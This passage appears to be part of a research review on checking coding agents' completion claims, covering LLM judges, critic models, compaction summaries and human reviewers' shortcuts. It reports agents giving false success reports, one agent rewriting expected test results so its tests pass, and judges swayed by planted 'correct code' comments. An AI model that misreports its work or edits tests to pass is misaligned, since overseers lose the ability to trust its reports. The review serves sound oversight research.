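Part of the reason may be that the judges read truncated records of the runs. When Advani trained simple statistical detectors on the same runs, the text they received included only the first 300 characters of each tool result and the first 200 of each set of tool arguments. Advani does not say whether the judges read this shortened version. If they did, the line that showed whether the task was complete may often have been missing.

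Long records are also hard to follow even when they are complete. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled 200 samples of coding agents' behaviour, and three models judged the same samples. The models agreed well with the people on narrow matters, such as whether the agent had read a file. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action across a long log and working out what the actions mean together. Checking a claim that a whole task is complete requires the same kind of tracking.

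Step-by-step reading can work very well when the record is short and the fault is plain. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a scripted support desk. A small judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of four types of fault that did not alter the reply. It flagged clean runs equally often, because its input was identical for both. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. Advani's turn-by-turn prompt did not produce this gain, presumably because real agents' mistakes are harder to spot than planted ones.

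In other comparisons, checking the system itself was more accurate than reading alone. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate desktop software, a judge that read the agents' records matched human verdicts on 95 of 120 tasks, while a program that inspected the application's state matched them on 113. The judge often saw only a narrow window of a terminal and had to guess the rest. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges with tools and access to the environment scored on average 0.13 higher than judges that only read on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms.

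### Newer judges on the same benchmark

Advani's judges are old by late-2026 standards. The closest later test is *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), which used about 3,700 retail and airline conversations from tau2-bench. Its four judges included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

In one setup, the judge saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, and was told to prioritize company policy and task resolution. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.73 in this setup, and 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. In another setup, the judge saw neither the tool calls nor the goal, rated how the conversation would have felt to a shopper, and scored 0.49. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that access to evidence determines how reliable a judge is. They may well be right, but the two judges also answered different questions, so the design cannot separate the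 effect of the evidence from the effect of the question.

The 0.73 figure also doesn't show that newer models have overcome the problem Advani found. The later test counts every kind of failure, including the easy ones that the agent openly admits, which Advani's main comparison left out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as a judge in both studies, and in the later one all four judges ranked the agents in much the same order. Some of the apparent progress therefore probably comes from the easier mix of failures.

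Averaging several judges' scores did not help when two agents were closely matched. Bodhwani and colleagues tried to pick the better agent in pairs with nearly equal success rates by averaging the four judges' scores. The average chose the worse agent in 27 of 87 pairs, as often as the best single judge did, because the judges tended to go wrong on the same pairs. A second model that reads the same text is therefore a weak safeguard. Claude Opus 4.8 also favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to GPT-5.5's ratings, which matters to a team whose agent and critic come from the same company.

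A team cannot adopt either 0.65 or 0.73 as its own figure. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so in general they do not carry over from one agent to another. A team needs to measure its judge on a sample of its own agent's work for which somebody has checked the outcomes.

### The telecom contrast

Only 15 of the 442 failed telecom runs were false successes. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and the customer has to rely on its report of the result. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also controls part of the system and can check its state. An agent that says it has fixed the phone may learn from the customer's next message that the phone still does not work. It then has to try again or give up.

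The other telecom figures fit this account. Agents admitted failure in 79% of the failed runs. Telecom runs also failed less often, 11% of the time compared with 22% in the other two domains, as one would expect if some customers' objections led to a successful second attempt.

But this is a single domain, and Advani makes no causal claim about the result. Fixing a phone differs from issuing a refund in many ways besides who can see the outcome. Telecom tasks may suit these models better, or may lead more naturally to a handover to a human, which counts as an honest failure.

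The phrase search may also have missed some false successes in telecom, since many of its patterns describe bookings, refunds and orders. A closing line such as "your mobile data is now working" matches none of them and would count as ambiguous. These misses cannot explain the whole contrast, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would rise to about 21%, less than half the share in either of the other domains.

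A proper test would give the same agents the same airline tasks twice, once with a customer who can open the booking and once with one who cannot. Until someone runs it, the telecom result is a good reason to let a second party use the software before the agent finishes, as the developer with the missing tables did by restarting the server, but it can't be used to predict how many false reports that would prevent.

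### Comments that declare the code correct

A completion claim can also appear in the code itself. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect program per problem. They removed all comments and asked six models whether each program was correct. Then they added a one-line comment at the top reading "correct code" and asked again.

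The table gives the share of incorrect Python programs that four of the judges accepted.

| Judge | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% |

The judges also accepted more of the correct programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 64.2% of the correct Python programs without the comment and 82.8% with it. Its average accuracy over correct and incorrect programs rose slightly, from about 72% to 74%. The comment made the judge more lenient without making it much worse at telling good code from bad, but that leniency still lets wrong code in at a merge.

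Comments claiming that an expert wrote the code had little effect. A comment that misdescribed the task cut GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Adding eight unused functions raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance of incorrect Python programs from 36.5% to 53%. When Moon and colleagues told Gemini to write test cases before deciding, the "correct code" comment raised its acceptance of incorrect programs by 6.7 percentage points instead of 11.7, but its accuracy on programs without any added comment fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

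The percentages describe six models that are now several generations old, but the weakness persists, at least in part, in newer ones. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that cues about authority, length or earlier refinement still sway models that judge code. Accuracy rose when the cue pointed to the right answer and fell sharply when it pointed to the wrong one, especially on hard cases. Two of the judges were small Qwen models, and larger models may not share their weaknesses, but GPT-based judges also changed their decisions, though less uniformly. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes the evidence on code judges as mixed. Reasoning models judge code better than others do, but repeated runs of the same judge disagree, and the wording of the prompt can change the verdict.

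### Reviewers that reject correct code

Prompt wording can also lead a reviewer to reject correct work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to judge whether the code met the written requirement without running anything. They saw no work report, and therefore no claim of success.

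The simplest prompt called for a yes or no answer. A longer one also called for an explanation, and the longest called for a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The results below are for HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

| Judge | Prompt | Correct code rejected | Buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| | With explanation | 58.5% | 0.0% |
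| | With explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| | With explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| | With explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes or no | 25.6% | 8.5% |
| | With explanation | 23.2% | 7.3% |
| | With explanation and fix | 34.1% | 5.5% |

GPT-4o's average accuracy over correct and buggy code fell from about 86% with the shortest prompt to 63% with the longest. On MBPP, another of the three sets, the longest prompt prevented nearly all of the 19 false acceptances GPT-4o made with the shortest, but caused 267 more false rejections. By contrast, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed little until it had to supply a fix, and Mistral Small 3.1 became more lenient on HumanEval when it had to explain its verdict. Even so, all five models rejected more correct HumanEval programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest.

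To find where the false rejections came from, Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations by the main reason the model gave. In 48.2%, the reason was faulty logic, often alleged without an example that anyone could test. Another 14.1% rested on an invented requirement, 13.2% on boundary cases and 11.7% on a misreading of the requirement. Objections to style or speed were rare. Some explanations contradicted the verdict. When GPT-4o's did, it had nearly always rejected a program that the explanation described as fine.

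Even when a reviewer correctly rejects code, its explanation may lead an agent to repair the wrong thing. With the longest prompt, the models' explanations of real bugs matched the visible symptom more than 90% of the time, but matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

These results do not contradict Advani's. One group of judges read long conversations that ended with good news, and the other read short functions under prompts that increasingly invited criticism. Missing evidence can also lead judges to accept bad work or reject good work. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges of agents that operate phones accepted work that met only some of the requirements, and rejected successful work when the change did not show on the screen. A team that tells its critic to be thorough, explain every finding and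 propose repairs may get a stricter critic that is no better at distinguishing good work from bad.

Running the code reduced false rejections. Whenever a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix changed nothing or broke something. Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on the larger MBPP set. The number of buggy programs accepted rose slightly in most settings. Part of the improvement followed from the test design, because the benchmark's tests also define which programs count as correct. A reviewer of a new feature has no such tests, and the agent may have written the tests that come with the pull request.

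## Why people and later agents rely on the summary

A work report takes about a minute to read, but checking the change behind it may take an hour. The reviewer usually did not watch the agent work, so they have no account of their own to compare with the agent's. As Yang and colleagues point out, the report then becomes the main record of what happened, both for the developer and for any agent that resumes the work in a fresh context. They found unfaithful claims in 37.24% of the reports they sampled, which is a good reason to check, but checking everything would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

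Code is also slower to review when somebody else wrote it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. One developer compared reviewing such code to reading another person's handwriting. Another spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because they had not written the code. An agent told to fix one thing may also alter others, so the developer feels obliged to read the whole change again after every repair.

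People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the risk of not checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or more was at stake. Accepting a report unchecked can be reasonable for a throwaway prototype, but it is a poor choice when nobody can undo a mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention the database erasures by an agent from the company Replit as an example of an irreversible error, though they do not say whether a false report played any part.

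Developers can rely on reports without trusting them much. According to a 2025 Stack Overflow survey cited in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), nearly half of the developers who use AI coding tools do not trust the output. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on overseeing coding agents, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a concern, but 11 wanted the agent to check in with them only at key milestones.

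### What developers inspect

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Sixteen used agents several times a week, and twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, probably because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. They mostly described reviewing its work afterwards.

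Some reviewed thoroughly. One went through the diff file by file, starting with the most important features, and another read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know how the code worked. But the interviews also turned up four shortcuts:

- **Judging the plan.** Developers who had agreed a plan with the agent assumed that it had followed the plan, and reviewed that instead of the code.
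- **Relying on tests.** They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One had the agent run the tests and show the results, because this was easier than reading the code.
- **Skimming.** They glanced over outputs, explanations and change summaries for anything odd. One read the agent's closing summary and concluded that it "did the right thing based on what it said".
- **Deferring on unfamiliar ground.** They trusted the agent when they did not know the technology. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

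The agent writes or helps to write both the plan and the summary, so comparing them shows only whether its account is consistent. In the database repair, the account was consistent but the tables were still missing. Test results are better evidence, although several of the developers acknowledged that this depends on the quality of the tests. One developer also gained confidence when two different agents gave similar answers. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the agents miss the same errors, as the model judges in the study by Bodhwani and colleagues often did.

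These are developers' descriptions of their own habits, mostly from one well-resourced company, so they cannot show how often a shortcut leads someone to accept bad work. People with less experience or larger tasks may well take more shortcuts.

### How often people miss a hidden defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured what people miss by giving 36 participants six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail. In the other two it was wrong but passed the checks, because the defect affected an edge case or a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

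Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. They missed it in the other 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a team learns little by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 when they had not, though they probably spent some of the extra time on the repair.

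Programming skill seemed to help. The six beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Reviewers may check more carefully for a short while after a visible failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The drop fits the researchers' earlier interviews, in which one person described checking an AI system's work at first and then becoming "mindless" once it was doing well.

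Participants also fixed more hidden defects in the second half of the experiment (18 of 35) than in the first (10 of 36). The researchers showed them their earlier results between the two halves, which may have helped, but practice may have helped too. Everyone could read the agent's messages throughout, so the experiment cannot show how much those messages contributed to the missed defects.

### Anchoring and over-reliance

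*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the mental habits behind such misses. The researchers watched seven students and seven professionals program for an hour each and labelled 2,013 actions, 808 of which involved a language model. Participants mostly used chat assistants such as ChatGPT, so they were deciding whether to use suggested code and did not receive reports on finished work.

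The study uses "fixation" for anchoring and related habits, in which a developer keeps acting on an initial assumption after evidence contradicts it. Fixation affected 76 of the 808 actions, and developers later undid 33 of those. One participant pasted in ChatGPT's code for reading a file and got an error. She blamed the programming environment and repeatedly tried copies of the same code before noticing that the file path was wrong. A work report can supply such an assumption, as the agent's explanation could have done in the database repair.

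Over-reliance was more common. In 102 actions, developers preferred a suggestion because it came from an automated source, without evidence that it was better. One developer, who did not want to deal with HTML, pasted ChatGPT's code for a dashboard without reading it. When the code failed, he did the same with another assistant until a version ran without errors. Developers undid about 22% of these actions, compared with 29% of all actions that involved a language model. The suggestions may have been good, or the hour may have ended before anyone found the faults.

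Zhou and colleagues linked 56.4% of developers' actions involving a language model to some bias, compared with about 44% of their other actions. Developers undid the biased actions no more often than the rest, so the figure does not mean that more than half were mistakes. Anchoring can also lead people to reject correct AI output. After a faulty first answer, one participant dismissed a later, correct one because it seemed to repeat the first. After a week of poor work from an agent, a reviewer may reject good work for the same reason.

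### Whether an explanation persuades reviewers

No published experiment appears to have had people review the same agent's work with and without its summary. The nearest comparison is *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), which studied an AI reviewer's comments on other people's code. In it, 34 people who knew Python each judged nine small pull requests that GPT-4o had recommended accepting or rejecting. The recommendations came with one of three amounts of explanation, and each participant saw three requests with each amount.

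| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Average trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation alone | 66.7% | 3.41 |
| The recommendation and its reasons | 89.2% | 3.77 |
| The same, plus explanations attached to lines of code | 77.5% | 3.99 |

Adding reasons made people much more likely to follow the recommendation. But every recommendation matched the project's real decision, so the experiment did not test whether reasons would also make people more likely to follow a wrong one. Because of a programming error, some pull requests also appeared in certain formats more often than in others, which may have affected the comparison.

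Agreement was lower with line-by-line explanations than with reasons alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that detail gives readers something to dispute. Everyone whose comments questioned the AI's reasoning had seen the detailed version. If they are right, a short, plausible work report could be more persuasive than one that ties each claim to a specific line.

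Wrong advice misleads people in some other kinds of work. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, participants who saw incorrect AI suggestions made more wrong decisions than a control group that saw none. Confident wording alone can change a model judge's verdict, as Advani showed by rewriting closing messages, but there is still no comparable test on people who review agents' code.

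### Descriptions that do not match the diff

Evidence from real projects suggests that human reviewers are more discerning. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 closed pull requests from five coding agents with the diffs. They used a formula based on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its language suited the type of task. The formula marked 406 requests (1.7%) as mismatched. Maintainers merged 28.3% of these and 80.0% of the rest, and a clear gap remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent.

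Maintainers therefore did not approve whatever an agent described. This is plausible because many mismatches are easy to see. Gong and colleagues sorted 432 fully or partly mismatched requests by hand, and 45.4% of them had descriptions that included changes the agent had not made. If a description mentions new tests and the diff contains no test file, a reviewer can notice the mismatch in seconds.

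The results for individual agents make the picture less clear.

| Agent | Mismatched requests | Merged, if mismatched | Merged, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |

Copilot produced more than half of the mismatched requests, and maintainers merged only eight of those. They merged most of the mismatched requests from the other four agents, about 62%, compared with 82% of those agents' other requests, so reviewers still seem to have stopped some of the mismatched ones.

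Many of the Copilot requests may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs, markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A maintainer can be right to close an empty request without having caught a false claim. Mismatched requests also drew slightly fewer comments and reviews, so there is little sign that reviewers disputed the descriptions. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier research which found that abandonment, duplicates, and failing builds or tests account for most rejections of agents' pull requests.

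The formula also found only 55% of the real mismatches in a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, and about a quarter of the requests it flagged were not clear mismatches. It could not detect a false claim that a bug is fixed, because a description can match the diff exactly while the bug remains. The study is good evidence that reviewers stop some false descriptions of what changed, but it provides much less evidence about false claims that the change works.

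For such claims, a project's history with an agent may matter more to reviewers than the description. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for performance problems, including 111 Copilot fixes that maintainers merged or rejected without written comment. The merged and rejected fixes had descriptions of the same length, with the same claims. But the merged fixes came from repositories that had accepted more of agents' earlier work. These repositories had typically accepted 13 previous Copilot pull requests, compared with 1.5 for the rejected fixes. A good record is some evidence of quality, but it doesn't show whether a particular fix works.

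Sometimes no person leaves a review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that among agents' pull requests with recorded reviews, 57.63% had reviews only from AI agents and 8.08% had reviews only from people. A maintainer may have read the code without commenting, but one who merges because an AI reviewer approved the change is relying on another model's summary.

### How an interrupted script became a confirmed result

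An agent that takes over from an earlier session can depend on the summary more heavily than a person does, because it may have no other account of the work. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approaches that limit, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. This step is called compaction. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026), one user's account of their own sessions, describes how it went wrong on 11 July 2026:

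1. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 started a script that sent a list of queries to an outside service and was supposed to save the answers in a file.
2. The first two queries, labelled A1 and A2, succeeded, and their results appeared in the terminal.
3. A time limit stopped the script before it could save its results. The exit code was 143, which meant that the system had told the program to terminate.
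4. The compaction summary listed A1 and A2 as completed, with specific results, and left out the exit code.
5. A new session, on Claude Opus 4.6, received the summary and treated both results as confirmed.
6. The user mentioned the results in a separate chat with Claude. Both the user and the chat model took them as established.
7. An inspection of the output file found no successful results, only 11 queries that had all failed.

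The summary described the on-screen results accurately enough, but it presented them as the outcome of a completed run. The exit code was in the full run record. The new session had only the summary, which would have read much the same if the script had finished normally. The session could have opened the output file, but nothing in the summary gave it a reason to.

If the script stopped before it saved anything, the 11 failed queries in the file presumably came from another run, but the author does not say which. The author also reports three similar failures from the same two days, including a database synchronisation that had not worked for 20 days while the model reported it as operational, but does not trace these to compaction. The account covers one person's experience with one set-up, so it shows how partial output can become an accepted fact through a summary, but not how often that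 happens.

### Why a coordinating agent is exposed in the same way

A coordinating agent divides a job among subagents, which each work in their own context and return a short report. A coordinator that receives only these reports is in the same position as the new session in the July case. It does not read the records that show the exit codes, the filtered outputs and the skipped checks. It plans the next steps from the reports, passes some of their claims to other subagents as facts, and then writes its own summary for the person who requested the work.

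Qualifications are easily lost as findings are passed along. In the case of the silent desktop application, the main agent reported a subagent's guess as the established cause. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 may not verify subagents' claims, which suggests that the problem is not limited to a few sessions.

The risk also grows with the number of reports. If one report in ten contains a false claim that matters, and the errors are independent, a coordinator that combines ten reports will receive at least one such claim about 65% of the time. In practice the errors may not be independent, because subagents often share a model and may share a mistaken instruction, so several can make the same false claim.

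A coordinator can open files and run commands more quickly than a busy developer, if the harness allows it. How often coordinators do this without being told to is unknown. When they don't, a person who reads "all four parts are complete and tested" in the final report may have to search two agents' records to find out whether anyone ran the tests.

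## Deciding what the reviewer sees and in what order

A reviewer's habits are hard to change, but what the reviewer receives is fairly easy to change. At a minimum, the reviewer needs the task and the finished software, which they can try out without knowing how the agent built it. The code changes show where the agent worked and which parts it left alone. The full run record adds the agent's commands, their outputs and its commentary. The agent's work report adds a conclusion, which makes it the quickest to read and the easiest to accept.

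Whoever designs the review also has to decide whether the checks come from the requirements alone or also from the agent's claims, and whether the reviewer can run the software or only read. Advani's judges only read, and their results were poor. If a team never discusses these choices, its reviewers will normally see the agent's description before the diff, because pull requests present them in that order.

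### Checking at four points in the run

Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of checking an agent's work, using seven coding models from five companies. One critic model, Qwen3.7-Plus, did all the independent reviews. It was cheaper than every coding model except DeepSeek V4-Flash, and cost less than a quarter as much per token as Qwen3.7-Max.

The agents worked on command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench, such as configuring a web server, and real bugs in open-source projects from SWE-bench Verified. After a pilot, the researchers chose 31 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, with some that agents usually solved, some that they usually failed and some in between. For SWE-bench, they started with 30 tasks of varying difficulty and adjusted the set after seeing how the agents did. They planned for each model to attempt every task three times under every design. The final sets seem to have been slightly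 smaller, because the increments between published scores fit 28 Terminal-Bench tasks for most models and 29 SWE-bench tasks.

Without any of the 17 designs, the agents succeeded in 55.1% of attempts on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench. A team whose agents nearly always succeed has less to gain than these benchmarks suggest.

At the start of a run, the harness can tell the agent to run its work the way a user would, read the output and fix what is wrong. This instruction can go in the system prompt, which holds the harness's standing instructions, or be added to the user's request. The harness can also send up to four reminders during the work. Without reminders, only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which agents edited files were followed by a recognisable check before the agent edited again or stopped.

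A completion gate can send the agent back once when it tries to finish. Some gates prompted the agent to check its work. Others returned a message that automated verification had found the task incomplete, though no verification had run. The remaining option is independent review by a critic.

The table gives average gains in percentage points of attempts solved, and costs as multiples of the cost without any added checking.

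| Where the harness steps in | Designs | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gate that asks for a check | 5 | +0.7 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.13 for one design | 1.20 for the same design |
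| Completion gate that rejects the work | 3 | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Independent review by a critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

On Terminal-Bench, three of the four critic designs beat every completion gate. The SWE-bench result is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained 13.8 to 20.7 points from independent review. The other six models gained an average of only 1.9 to 4.8 points, depending on the critic design, compared with 4.8 to 6.7 from gates that simply rejected their work. A bare rejection gives the agent no information about what is wrong, so part of a critic's benefit may come from making the agent look again.

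The critic still adds much less work than a bare rejection, because the agent can stop if the critic finds no fault. A bare rejection always leads to more work, typically 12 to 19 further steps on Terminal-Bench, and that work can do damage. In one task, the agent had to set up a server that publishes whatever a user pushes to two branches. After a gate prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck its work, the model pushed extra text to both branches as a test, left the text there and failed the task.

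The instructions and reminders add so little overhead that a team could reasonably use them as well. Reminders even reduced the text that agents generated by 14% to 25% on Terminal-Bench. But these measures still leave the agent to check itself, and the check it picks may not test what the task requires. One agent confirmed that a document compiled cleanly but overlooked word substitutions it had made against the task's rules.

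Zhang and colleagues also had people compare games, 3D scenes and other visual work from 18 tasks, made with and without added checking. The raters did not know which was which. Work that a critic had reviewed won more comparisons than it lost, by 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points. The margin was between −3.2 and +2.7 points for the instructions, reminders and gates. Much of the difference again comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which had margins of 71 to 92 points with a critic, while the other six averaged roughly 4 to 13.

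### An input the agent had not tried

One Terminal-Bench task is to write a regular expression (a text-search pattern) that extracts dates from log lines containing an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5 assumed that the address comes before the date. In a run without review, it tested its pattern on lines such as "192.168.1.1 2023-05-15". When a few tests failed, it decided that the expected results were wrong and changed them. All 39 tests then passed and it saved the pattern, but the pattern failed the task's grading.

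In another run, the same model saved a pattern with the same fault and said it was finished. A task-first critic, which had the task, the changes and access to the workspace, ran the pattern on a test line it wrote, "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", and the pattern found nothing. The critic reported that the work met seven of eight requirements and sent the failing line back to the agent. The agent's first repair also found nothing on such lines, so the agent kept debugging until the pattern found the date. The final version passed.

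A reviewer who reran the agent's 39 tests would have seen them all pass. The requirement is only that the line contains an address, so anyone who wrote test lines from it had a fair chance of putting the date first.

In a third run, MiniMax-M2.5 found this fault without a critic. After a completion gate flagged its work as incomplete, it wrote new tests, tried a line in which the date came first, and repaired the pattern. A critic has the advantage of not having already settled on an interpretation, though it can still make the same mistake as the agent.

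Sometimes the critic can avoid that risk by comparing the work with something that already behaves correctly, so that it doesn't have to work out the right answer itself. Another task was to rewrite an old COBOL program in Python, and Qwen3.7-Max's version passed the agent's own checks. The critic gave both programs a shortened transaction that pushed an account balance below zero. The Python program wrote a minus sign that the record format had no room for, so its file was 103 bytes long and the original's was 102.

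### More rounds and more critics

Zhang and colleagues also tried repeating the review on Terminal-Bench. In these runs the critics were claim-guided and received the task and the changes.

| Review | Attempts solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
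| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

When several critics reviewed the same work, each had its own context and did not see the others' findings. If any critic objected, the work was sent back. In later rounds, the critic received the repaired version, its previous checklist, and a warning that its earlier verdict carried no authority.

The second round provided most of the benefit of extra rounds, and two more added only half a point. Four critics did nearly as well as four rounds and cost 19% less, because the agent received all the objections together and made its repairs all at once. But nobody reviewed those repairs, which matters when acceptance depends on the review.

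The averages also don't show how much the results differed between models. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. All the critics ran on the same model, so they probably missed some of the same problems. Critics from different companies might add more, although Bodhwani and colleagues found that even judges from different companies tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

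### What the gains leave open

Zhang and colleagues measured how many tasks the agents solved, but a reviewer needs to know how often the critic approves faulty work. Even under the best Terminal-Bench design, agents failed 35% of their attempts. The critic presumably approved faulty work in some of those attempts. In others, it found the fault but the agent did not fix it. In one case, the critic correctly reported that a program did not clean up after a cancelled job, and the run then reached its 45-minute limit. A team would treat these failures very differently, because only the first kind puts bad work into the project with a false report.

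A critic that is wrong about many tasks can still increase the number solved if its objections prompt the agent to test more, as the success of bare rejections shows. A team that wants to rely on a critic's approval should therefore have someone check a sample of the approved work.

The comparison also cannot show how much of the benefit came from running the software, because every critic could run it. Other evidence suggests that running it matters. Jin and Chen's reviewers rejected correct code far less often once their objections had to survive a test. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether programs met security requirements 87.99% of the time when it saw a record of the program under attack, and 61.16% of the time when it read the source code.

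However, those two figures measure different things. A record shows whether one attack succeeded, while a judge of the source code has to consider every possible attack. Running the software gives a reviewer more reliable evidence but covers less of its behaviour, and the reviewer still has to choose inputs that matter.

Running code also takes more preparation. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that each task may need its own environment and that tests may not distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Reading takes less work, though style sways a reader more easily than someone who runs the code. Reading may well be enough for a change to wording or documentation, but when the agent claims that something works, the reviewer should be able to try it.

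### Requirements or claims as the starting point

Task-first critics gained more than claim-guided critics in three of the four pairings that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Benchmark | What the critic received | Task-first gain | Claim-guided gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Task and changes | +6.9 | +5.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Task, changes and run record | +9.5 | +8.4 |
| SWE-bench | Task and changes | +6.6 | +5.1 |
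| SWE-bench | Task, changes and run record | +3.9 | +6.1 |

These differences are small. One point is about six attempts out of nearly 600, and the largest gap, 2.2 points in favour of claim-guided review, is about 13. Agents often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so gaps this small could be due to chance. The results also varied by model, with GLM-5.2 gaining more from claim-guided review in all four pairings.

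Another problem with the top row is that its two sets of runs started from different baselines. The claim-guided runs rose from 56.8% to 62.7%, and the task-first runs rose from 55.1% to 62.0%. Measured from the lower baseline, claim-guided review would have gained 7.6 points, more than the 6.9 points task-first review gained.

Even a clear win for task-first review would not show that a team should withhold the agent's claims, because the two kinds of critic differed only in their instructions. Both could read everything the agent had said about its work when they had the run record, and neither received the work report when they had only the changes. The claim-guided critics were also told to treat each claim as a hypothesis and try to disprove it. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared two sceptical reviewers, neither of which resembles a developer who reads "all tests pass" and then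 checks less carefully. A direct test would give the same critic the same instructions with and without the report, and count the false claims it accepted.

Zhang and colleagues varied whether the critic received the run record, which contains the agent's claims and much else. On Terminal-Bench, the record added about 2.5 points for both claim-guided and task-first critics. On SWE-bench, it added one point for claim-guided critics but lowered the score of task-first critics by 2.7. It made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive on these benchmarks, and on the visual tasks the critics did better without it. The researchers recommend showing the critic only the task and the changes by default, which seems sensible as long as the reviewer can ask for the record when something needs explaining.

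#### Claims as leads

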